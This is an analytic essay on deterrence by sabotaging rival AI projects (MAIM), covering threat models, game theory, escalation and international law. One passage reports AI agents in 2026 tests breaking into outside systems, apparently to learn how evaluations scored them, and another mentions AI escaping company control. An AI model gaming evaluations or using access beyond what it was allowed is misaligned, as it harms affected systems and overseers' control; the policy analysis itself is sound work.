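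What happens during the delay matters as well as its length. If a government gained three years for alignment research by bombing its rival, the rival would probably use those years to move its AI projects into dispersed, hardened sites under military control, and would treat the attacker as its main threat. Researchers would have more time, but they would work under greater secrecy and strong pressure to build weapons first.

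## Whether the threat would be believed and obeyed

Even a very large attack would probably delay an American or Chinese AI project by only a few years. The threat of one could still keep a government from starting a project, if that government expected the attack to come and would rather give up the project than suffer it. The state making the threat would also have to decide whether to carry it out, since doing so could start a war.

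### Two decisions that depend on each other

A small model shows how the two decisions are connected. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state races to superintelligence if

(1 − q × d) × G > q × L

G is what the state gains if the project succeeds. Here q is only the chance that a rival attacks, and d is the chance that an attack stops the project. L is any punishment added to the attack, such as strikes on factories unrelated to AI. The model leaves out the cost of the project.

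Suppose a state gains G = 100 if its project isn't stopped, and suffers a punishment L if it is attacked, even if the attack fails. If the chance of an attack is 50 percent and the chance that it works is 30 percent, racing is worth 85 before any punishment, and L must exceed 170 to deter the state. If both chances are 90 percent, racing is worth only 19 before punishment, and an L of about 21 is enough.

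The threatening state attacks only if

d × H > r × W

A state has reason to carry out its threat against an AI project if the harm it expects to avert exceeds the harm it expects from a resulting war. For example, if stopping the project would avert 100 units of harm, and an attack has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that would do 200 units of harm, the expected harm from war is 40 units. An attack with a 90 percent chance of success averts 90 units on average, so it is worth the risk. An attack with a 30 percent chance averts only 30, so the state holds back.

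The effectiveness of the attack, d, therefore affects deterrence in two ways. A weak attack leaves the racing state with a good chance of success, and it also gives the rival little reason to attack. A racing state that knows this will expect q to be low as well, so a punishment that depends on the attack will do little to deter it.

Heavier punishment cannot easily make up for a weak attack. Abecassis, in MIRI's essay, thinks MAIM would need heavier punishment because the stakes outweigh a delay. But that would require broader attacks, which make war more likely. If they raised the chance of war, r, from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected loss from war would be 100, and the threatening state would hold back even if d were 90 percent.

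### The price of giving in

In their 2025 critique of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND doubted that an attacker could reach what might be hundreds of targets. Suppose there are 200, and each attack has a 95 percent chance of success. On average, ten targets would survive, and the targeted government could give any chips in them to its leading project. An attacker has to destroy enough targets that the remaining ones cannot support a serious project.

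The objection that a state loses its project whether it halts or is attacked describes the case where L is zero. Racing is then the better choice whenever there is any chance that sabotage won't come or will fail, and only the cost of the project gives the state a reason to stop.

The objection is strong against a threat that comes with no offer, but weaker if the threatening state has stopped its own project and would resume it only if the other raced. Such an offer can make a nearly sufficient threat work, though it does little for a weak one. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 25 to a state that gives in. If q and d are both 90 percent, racing is worth 19, so the state gives in without any added punishment. If q is 50 percent and d is 30 percent, the added punishment, L, would still have to exceed 120.

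A state that wants to avoid an attack can also try to lower H, the harm its rival fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the United States could show that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI let it overpower them. In the model, an attack with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if H is above about 44. A promise would not have to remove all of the rivals' fear, because even one they only half believed might bring H close to that level.

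### Small leads and unknown attackers

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear retaliation so likely that nobody starts a nuclear war. They think MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, clear visibility, clear attribution, and a shared understanding of how the standoff works. They are unsure whether it has the other three: means of retaliation that survive a first strike, retaliation that succeeds, and weapons that stay under their owners' control.

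Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage works whether or not anyone can trace it. This answers part of the objection, since poor attribution does not lower d. Poor attribution may even encourage attacks, because a victim that cannot identify the attacker is less likely to go to war. But it makes a threat harder to obey, because the victim may not know whose demands to meet.

If Wildeford and Delaney are right that neither country will get far ahead, H might be much smaller than MAIM assumes. But a small lead also makes weaker attacks useful. If China is six months behind, a six-month delay is enough to erase the American lead, provided China keeps working in the meantime. China would then be using sabotage to race rather than to enforce a ceiling. Someone who fears loss of control gains little from a six-month delay unless researchers use the time to make AI safer.

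Theft may be more attractive than sabotage. Stealing a model is much less likely to cause a war than bombing a data center, so it can be worth trying even with a modest chance of success. One commenter on the article counts theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. CNAS recommends that US policymakers prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

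### Fear of war

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of the threat is that the target country's own threats of retaliation could deter the attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders planning to shut down an American data center would have to consider that possibility, however small, and might choose to accept the risk of American domination instead.

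American leaders might also think China was bluffing. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He thinks China could show it was serious by starting with small attacks and working up to larger ones.

Whether a state would attack depends heavily on whether its leaders believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 500 units of harm, and its leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that the rival's project would bring it about. Then H is 100, as in the example. If they put the chance at 5 percent, H is 25, and even an attack certain to work would not be worth an expected 40 units of harm from war.

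Leaders could change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do the same if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

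The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 are weak evidence that a state would attack one in peacetime. Balents notes that they were retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Iran was already at war, so the strikes added little to the harm it was suffering. The same reasoning could apply in a conflict over Taiwan, when Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. The threat against a rival's AI project may be most believable when the two states are already fighting over something else.

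### When the two sides disagree about the attack

The racing state decides by its own estimate of d, and the threatening state by another. Suppose L is 20 and each government assumes that the other shares its estimate. The outcomes are then:

| | Racing state thinks d is 90% | Racing state thinks d is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatening state thinks d is 90%** | No race and no attack | Race, then attack |
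| **Threatening state thinks d is 30%** | No race, because a bluff works | Race, but no attack |

The worst outcome comes when the attacker and the defender are both confident. This is quite plausible, since each side knows things the other doesn't. A developer knows about its backups and hidden clusters, while a foreign intelligence service knows which of the developer's systems it has already broken into.

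The threatening state cannot easily correct the developer's mistake, because if it reveals the weakness it plans to exploit, engineers will repair it and d will fall. Missiles are easier to demonstrate, but they carry a greater risk of war. MAIM's supporters prefer cyberattacks because they do less harm, but they are among the hardest threats to make credible to a rival.

### Whether mutual restraint can be stable

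Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side gains by launching its missiles while the other can retaliate. The critics say that superintelligence offers a prize so large, perhaps infinite, that racing is better than restraint whatever the other side does.

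An infinitely valuable prize would outweigh any finite threat. The same reasoning would also make the threat perfectly credible, because if losing the race were infinitely bad, stopping a rival would justify any war. If the stakes are finite, whether the threat would be believed and obeyed depends on what the threatening state can see.

Suppose again that d is 90 percent, and that the threatening state can tell whether its rival is racing before it decides to attack. It will attack if the rival races, because it averts 90 units of harm while losing 40. It will not attack otherwise, because that would risk war for nothing. Racing is then worth 10 minus the punishment, L. If L is above 10, the rival does not race, the threatening state does not attack, and neither gains by changing course.

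If a state can't tell whether its rival is staying under the ceiling, it has to decide blindly whether to attack. The rival may then be attacked even if it complies, so complying no longer protects it. It does better to race, and the first state, expecting this, does better to attack. The critics are right that deterrence fails in this case. A stable standoff therefore requires good intelligence or inspections, and some assurance that a state that complies will be left alone.

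Other game theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster would be enough without threats. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

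David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. Tan thinks fear of disaster can work as RAND describes before a race begins, when each side can still choose to cooperate, but that it no longer restrains either side once both are racing. In his model, a worse disaster even widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational states deploy AGI at an expected loss.

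Tan's two remedies are a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AGI, and an agreement to share the prize. Punishment under MAIM resembles the first, since only the racing state suffers it. But in Tan's model the penalty has to be twice the harm the disaster would do to each state, because the disaster harms both. No threat is that large if the disaster is human extinction. Sharing the prize lowers G instead, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that a rival will risk war.

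The model that fits depends on how far the race has gone. The leading companies are competing, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues did not think China was set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, fear of a shared disaster may still be able to support an agreement between governments.

### Slowing a race without stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can push a determined rival toward less dangerous methods, which the model can also illustrate. Suppose a state can race in two ways. Handing research over to AI is worth 100 if it succeeds, but carries a 90 percent chance of attack. Keeping people in charge is slower and worth only 60, but carries a 20 percent chance of attack. If an attack has a 70 percent chance of working and brings no added punishment, the fast route is worth 37 on average and the slower one about 52. The state would therefore still race,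 but by the slower route that keeps people in charge.

Pushing a rival from a faster route to a slower one is much easier than deterring it completely, and this is probably the best argument for MAIM. The threatening state would still have to tell the two routes apart from abroad and refrain from attacking the slower one, which could also end in superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think a regime based on threats of sabotage would probably be safer than an unrestrained arms race, but that someone could still build dangerous AI under it.

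### Delaney's 25 percent

Delaney gets his estimate of about 25 percent for MAIM by multiplying the probabilities that China fears disempowerment (0.7), that attacks delay American AI by at least six months (0.6), and that the United States surrenders (0.6). By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power.

He describes the three steps as "largely independent", but the calculation doesn't require independence. Each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all three. Independence would matter if each figure were instead the overall chance of its step, because the chance of all three could then be anywhere from zero to 60 percent, depending on how the steps are correlated.

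The steps influence one another. As Delaney says of the last two, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If the chance of American surrender were only 20 percent, China's chance of a successful attack might fall to 30 percent, and the combined probability would be about 4 percent. If the chance of surrender were 90 percent, China's chance of a successful attack might rise to 80 percent, and the combined probability to about 50 percent. The result could therefore depend heavily on how firm Washington looks.

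The second step also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters most want, in which Washington foresees the attacks and never races, so the threat works without any attack. Delaney acknowledges that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not visibly, but his three numbers do not measure how likely that is.

A reader who commented on the essay put the three chances at 90, 95 and 70 percent, or about 60 percent combined, and thought them highly correlated. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the second figure. The reader was counting low-level operations such as hacking, which need not cause a six-month delay, and put the chance of direct strikes at about 20 percent. The two estimates are closer than they look, since both treat cyberattacks as much more likely than missile strikes.

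### Companies and domestic politics

The model treats each country as one decision-maker. Delaney thinks this describes China fairly well, but in the United States private companies make many of the important decisions. A company hopes for profit rather than world dominance, and an attack would destroy its own buildings, so it might give up sooner than its government would like. But it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a war, so it might also continue when its government would rather stop.

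Private ownership can make it easier for a government to do nothing. Abecassis suggests that leaders may let companies go ahead because they fear that any intervention would spoil their country's chance of winning. The country could then race without anyone in government deciding to. Delaney expects the US government to take a larger role if China begins to attack. That would make the country behave more like the single actor in the model, but only after the threat had failed to prevent a race.

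Domestic politics could also work for or against a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a settlement as giving in to blackmail, while anti-war feeling could push a president toward one. Delaney thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, though he doubts that public opinion determines foreign policy in the short term. A president could also say the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. This would be easier now that many employees of American AI companies have asked for the means to slow down.

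Chinese leaders may not see the danger the threat is meant to address. Another reader of Delaney's essay thought 70 percent was too high for the first step, because China's technology executives can always assure the Party that they are only slightly behind. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

Even a government that wanted to obey might be unable to do so quickly. If an American company refused to shut down an AI system that had escaped its control, Colgan and colleagues think the government would realistically have to go to court. A foreign ultimatum would be a different kind of emergency, but the president would face many of the same legal obstacles. If China gave the United States three days to halt a training run, it might mistake a court hearing for defiance.

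## How an attack could widen into war

Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and Iraq was already at war with Iran when Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and could respond to an attack on a data center with far more force. Neither would gain from a general war over AI, but a limited attack could still lead to one.

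### Retaliation in kind

If China disabled an American cluster, the United States could disable a Chinese one and declare the matter closed. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, explains in the Perry World House collection why the prospect of such an exchange might not deter China. A state that is losing the AI race may welcome the exchange, because it would sacrifice a project that was probably going to come second anyway to stop one that was about to win.

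Mueller therefore thinks a state would have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI sector. But if it then hit ports or power stations, the conflict would spread beyond AI. Mueller expects that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, but neither side can be certain beforehand where the limit is.

Mueller notes that a state can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because a strike on them then looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centers placed far from cities. That should save lives and reduce the pressure to retaliate, but leaders may also find it easier to order an attack that will kill few people.

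### Sabotage that looks like the start of a war

Hackers who want to stop one training run may break into the same power grid that they would attack at the start of a war. If a data center in Virginia and the area around it lost power during a crisis over Taiwan, American commanders would have to consider that the hackers might also be inside the systems that supply nearby bases. China might have wanted only to ruin the training run, but the commanders couldn't tell that from the outage.

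Fearon points out that cyber intrusions make leaders less sure of their own forces, since they cannot tell a rival's sabotage from an ordinary fault. If both sides have this problem, he thinks it could make war slightly less likely, because a complicated military operation becomes riskier to start. In a crisis, however, it could also lead to escalation, because a commander who suspects that the missiles may soon fail has a reason to fire them before they do. Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to move.

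Automation could leave less time to clear up a mistake. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before people understand what is happening. He thinks even hotlines may be too slow unless governments prepare them for such a crisis. Mueller, however, assumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong. Both could be right if people still make the final decision but make it within minutes, relying on information from automated systems.

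### Damage to other users of the same data center

Frontier developers share buildings, power lines and cloud providers with many other organizations. An attack aimed at a training run could therefore also cut off a hospital from its records or an army from its logistics software. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on targets including civilian infrastructure and nuclear command and warning systems.

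A strike on a commercial data center is unlikely to disable nuclear command directly. Fearon writes that nuclear weapon systems must already be "air-gapped" (physically separated from outside networks) to a significant degree, and that governments could separate them more rigorously. Ordinary military work is more exposed to such a strike. The more an army relies on commercial AI models for intelligence and planning, the more an attack on an AI company will look like an attempt to disrupt that work.

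A larger attack would be even harder to distinguish from general war. To delay an American or Chinese project by several years, an attacker would probably have to hit dozens of sites, including ordinary cloud servers that the government could reassign to AI research. The victim would see this as a campaign against its economy, even though the attacker might call it a limited operation against one project.

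### If only missiles would work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that strong cyber defenses could leave a missile strike as the only option. A worried government could then no longer start by corrupting its rival's data and seeing how the rival responded.

Hardening an AI project against cyber sabotage does not necessarily make war more likely, because fewer governments would attack if missiles were their only option. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weakly defended project has a 60 percent chance of being sabotaged, and that sabotage has a 5 percent chance of leading to war. The overall risk of war is then 3 percent. If a missile strike on a well-defended project would have a 50 percent chance of leading to war, hardening lowers the risk of war only if the chance of a strike is below 6 percent. That chance depends on how desperate the attacker would be, and a government that expected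 superintelligence to destroy it might be very desperate.

It is also unclear whether defenders will win. Fearon expects AI to help both with breaking into systems and with finding and fixing their vulnerabilities, and he does not know which effect would be greater if both sides had it. In *Against racing to AGI*, the two philosophers include carefully designed deterrence among the possible alternatives to a race.

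### Striking before the window closes

Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. The threat of attack therefore gives the racing state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to attack sooner. Strikes on chip factories add to the pressure to attack early, because they work best before most of the necessary chips are in place, when there is little evidence that anyone needs to be stopped.

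Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the superpowers had years to work out the ideas and habits that steadied the Cold War. Leaders could also believe that a deadline was near when it wasn't. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that a state that wrongly thinks it is losing might respond in extreme ways. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation.

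A state that expects an attack on its AI project may strike first to destroy the means of carrying it out. Mueller lists this among the ways a state could protect its AI, but warns that it could trigger a major war. He adds that a state that had already built AGI might attack others to keep them from catching up.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises that explored how American officials might behave under this kind of pressure. Participants recommended a US response to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give other officials a chance to object, so officials who believe they face a deadline could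 remove a safeguard when it is most useful.

China may not feel this pressure. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it could, and then put the technology to better use. Sabotage would work against that strategy.

### The commitment problem

War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but nobody can make it keep them later. The rival may therefore fight while it still has a chance, even though both would do better under the terms on offer.

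Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each normally gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Today that chance is 50 percent for both, and a war would cost each of them 15. Once the first state has superintelligence, its chance of winning will be 95 percent.

The second state can fight now and expect 50 − 15 = 35, or wait and get 5, so it fights. The first state also expects only 35 from war, and would gladly promise its rival 45 forever to avoid one. But after the shift it could take back 40 of the 45, and both governments know it. In this simple version, the weaker state fights when

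shift in power × value at stake > cost of war

A shift of 10 percentage points would not cause a war here, because waiting would bring the second state 40 rather than 35. Slow shifts are also less dangerous than sudden ones, since the rising state can offer concessions to make up for each small loss. This suggests that an intelligence recursion would be more dangerous than the gradual progress Mazarr expects.

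The argument holds even if the rising state is not malicious. American leaders might intend to leave China alone after building superintelligence, but Chinese leaders would still have to worry about the next president, who would inherit the same power and might have different intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible if the leading state will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

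Fearon's 2025 chapter gives a reason to doubt that power would shift so far. He compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI might make one country much stronger, but the other could still raise the risk, and a government fighting for its survival would accept a very high one. Most of the supposed jump to 95 percent would then not happen. Fearon concludes that the race to AGI does not justify panic or very dangerous policies.

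Anyone planning to bomb a data center should worry for the same reason. The victim could also escalate, and it might care more about an attack on its own territory than the attacker cared about stopping the project.

But Fearon's argument prevents war only if leaders believe it. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do, and he advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. The US government would find this hard, because companies seeking investment have good reasons to promise that AGI will be revolutionary, and they are more prominent in the debate than the government is.

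Mueller also considers how a state might make its promises more believable. It could leave itself vulnerable, but its rivals would have to believe they could do it enough harm to make it keep its word. A few nuclear warheads can do that much harm. The American AI sector would be difficult to keep vulnerable on purpose because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Regular access to the best models of a leader in AI might be such a reward, though a leader strong enough to do without its partners could still cut off access.

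### The hair-trigger argument

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in 2025 that MAIM would make these dangers worse, and Mazarr repeats the argument in his later essay. A government under MAIM would have to decide when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to attack, with no clear sign to go by. They thought the likely result was a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and a misreading could start a war.

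Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race instead of MAIM, and think even rational states could not avoid escalation without cooperative measures. Root's model of the United States and China gives some support for this. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other, even without a declared doctrine. Root also finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable, which is closer to RAND's concern.

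The reply shows that a world without MAIM would also be dangerous, but MAIM could still add to the danger. Suppose a Chinese data center catches fire. If the United States has never threatened to attack one, investigators will probably look for a faulty battery. If it has published a list of the attacks it is prepared to make, they will suspect sabotage much sooner, and China might retaliate for an accident.

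If Washington really had sabotaged the data center, the same list could help prevent a war by showing that the attack was only a low rung on the escalation ladder. A declared policy therefore makes real sabotage less dangerous but accidents more so. Data centers often have accidents, so a state that adopted MAIM would need a way to show quickly that it had not caused them.

The years of delay that MAIM is meant to produce may bring a risk of their own. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long approach to AGI in which nobody is sure what rivals can do. She thinks faster and more open development might be more stable. Brundage disagrees, because speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety. A delay with inspections would avoid much of the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but a delay that states enforced by secret sabotage would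 prolong that uncertainty.

Brundage would have a coalition threaten military action only in extreme cases, against a country that broke agreed safety and security standards. He sees this as very different from a pre-emptive war, which becomes more likely partly because no such standards exist.

### What the CNAS study proposed

American planning for an attack on Chinese AI became news in late August 2026, when CNAS published a study of superpowers and AGI by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) followed a report in the South China Morning Post and mocked the idea as simply bombing China's data centers "to smithereens".

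Stokes recommended an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project. Officials could well consider military strikes in such an exercise, and Wilkins also quotes the line that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But rehearsing a decision is not the same as recommending an attack, and officials might even conclude from the exercise that strikes were a bad idea. Stokes also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI and better tracking of progress toward AGI.

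Stokes also discusses sabotage by infiltrators and hackers, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Bombing would cross a much clearer threshold. A government can play down a cyberattack or keep it secret while it decides what to do, but it can't hide the bombing of a data center from its public.

Headlines saying that a Washington think tank wants to consider strikes could add to the risk, because a Chinese official who read nothing else might conclude that the United States was planning them. If the U.S. government runs the exercise, it will have to decide how much to tell Beijing about the exercise's purpose.

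### Intrusions that no government ordered

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into outside computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) compares such tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch.

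The companies disclosed these incidents, and no government appears to have mistaken them for an attack by a rival state. But if an American model looking for test answers broke into a Chinese laboratory and damaged a training run, Chinese investigators would find an American AI inside one of their most important projects, as they would expect if Washington were enforcing a ceiling. Washington would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. A state could also exploit the confusion by passing off real sabotage as a test that went wrong.

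Even careful investigators would make many false accusations if sabotage by states were rare. Suppose AI companies suffer 50 serious intrusions in a year, a rival state ordered one of them, and investigators judge each case correctly 90 percent of the time. On average they will blame the state correctly 0.9 times and wrongly 4.9 times, so an accusation has only about a 16 percent chance of being right. If they are correct 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to 67 percent, which is still weak grounds for a military strike.

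Attribution was also a central concern in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that had publicly promised swift retaliation for attacks on its AI would have less time to find out.

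The near-war in Biddle's headline began in the spring of 2026, when an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which cited four sources familiar with the episode.

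Boarding the ship would have caused a serious crisis, but nobody knows how China would have responded, so "almost started a war" is an overstatement. The episode is more useful as evidence about intelligence on AI projects. A boarding party could have checked the claim about the ship by opening the cargo. A false report that a Chinese laboratory had begun an intelligence recursion would be much harder to check, and nobody could undo a missile strike launched in response.

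Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned in August that simple AI tools were helping hostile actors undermine leaders' trust in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A few months earlier, his command had produced the false report on the ship without enemy involvement.

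The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could help them sort out such cases. A call would be most useful within hours of an intrusion, before either government had publicly accused the other. The caller would also need evidence, and the company whose agents had escaped might be the only one with the logs.

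## Enforcement and war in international law

If investigators found that China had sabotaged an American training run, the United States' lawful responses would depend on whether the sabotage was illegal and, if so, whether it was serious enough to justify force.

Stopping a forbidden AI project at home is law enforcement, because a law binds the company and the police have authority over it. Neither condition usually holds between states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that international law sets no limits on a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. If the same rule applies to AI, a state that never accepted a ceiling does not break international law by exceeding it.

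### The ban on force and threats

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another. The ICJ said in 1996 that a threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. A government that announces it will bomb any data center above a certain size has probably broken the rule already, unless the bombing would be legal. A threat to answer an attack with force is much easier to defend, and this is an important legal difference between ordinary deterrence and MAIM.

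The UN Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The first is authorization by the Security Council, which can act against any "threat to the peace", even before an attack. It can order sanctions and, if those would be inadequate, authorize military action. All UN members must carry out its decisions. If it ruled that a superintelligence project threatened the peace and authorized states to destroy it, the attack would be about as close to law enforcement as force between states can get. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

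The second exception is self-defense, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Force used in self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate.

### Whether a training run can be an imminent attack

In 1837 Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the American government demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". Many lawyers now accept that a state may use force shortly before it is attacked if it roughly meets this standard.

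Suppose a Chinese laboratory starts a 90-day training run, and American officials fear that the model will help China disarm the United States. Attacking the laboratory would clearly fail the *Caroline* test, which allows force in self-defense only when a threat leaves no time to deliberate and no other means of stopping it. Ninety days is enough time to deliberate, and the United States could still negotiate or impose sanctions. Even if the run succeeded, China would then have to use the model to design weapons, build them, and decide to attack.

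Some lawyers prefer a looser test of imminence. Nicholas Tsagourias of the University of Sheffield defended Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), on the West Point law blog Articles of War. He thinks imminence depends on the gravity of the threat, the enemy's capabilities and past attacks, and whether the defender has reached its "last window of opportunity". A country cannot defend itself after a nuclear strike has destroyed it, and it could be just as unable to defend itself once a rival has superintelligence.

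But Tsagourias also relied on Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, a long series of attacks by Iran and its allies, and Iran's possession of material for several warheads. A laboratory selling a chatbot is much weaker evidence of a planned attack. Tsagourias says the United States, Britain and Australia have adopted this approach to imminence, but concedes that their view may not represent that of the rest of the world.

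In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Articles of War, 2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, rejects Israel's claim of self-defense. Even on a broad view of self-defense, he would want persuasive evidence that the enemy could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, had taken concrete steps toward one, and could not be stopped any other way. Without such limits, he argues, self-defense would be virtually the same as preventive war.

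The "last window" argument would let states attack whenever their last chance to stop a threat was closing. This is especially risky with AI because the best time to strike chip factories may pass before there is any evidence of a threat, and states could then lawfully start wars on suspicion.

The self-defense argument is even weaker for loss of control. If a company's AI escapes and kills people, the company's government may never have planned an attack on anyone. A state can sometimes excuse an illegal act by arguing that it had to avert a grave danger, but the UN's International Law Commission does not allow this plea for breaches of peremptory norms, the rules that states cannot waive by agreement. Gill notes that the ban on force is widely accepted as one of these norms.

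The Security Council can act against a threat to the peace even if the threat is not deliberate. In 2014 it applied that term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Council therefore has better grounds than any single state for acting against the danger that most worries MIRI.

### How the Security Council judged Osirak

Israel called its 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor self-defense. Twelve days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned it as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council told Israel to refrain from further attacks "or threats thereof" and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. According to the Council's voting record, all 15 members, including the United States, voted in favor.

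The American position, quoted in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), was that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify force in self-defense. By that reasoning, the chance that a data center's products will one day be decisive in war would not alone justify attacking it.

Supporters of such an attack could reply that Iraq had accepted international inspections, and that the Council relied on the inspectors' testimony that the inspections had gone satisfactorily. A state that hid a cluster and turned inspectors away would get less sympathy. Few governments complained when Israel bombed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007. Gill answers that silence does not create a right to destroy other countries' weapons programs, and that nearly all states would have to accept such a right before it became law.

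Gill thinks states sometimes tolerate illegal force. His examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999, and perhaps the Syrian strike. In his view, a negotiated settlement was practically impossible in each case, and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. States might likewise tolerate the destruction of one hidden cluster after its owner had refused every offer to settle. A campaign against dozens of American or Chinese sites would be much harder to excuse.

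The wars with Iran have further strained the rule. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense, according to Just Security, although the legal scholar Marko Milanovic thought the operation almost certainly illegal. In March 2026 the United States told the Security Council in a letter that its new attack on Iran was "necessary and proportionate" (McBrien 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). It argued that any judgment of imminence should take into account decades of Iranian misconduct.

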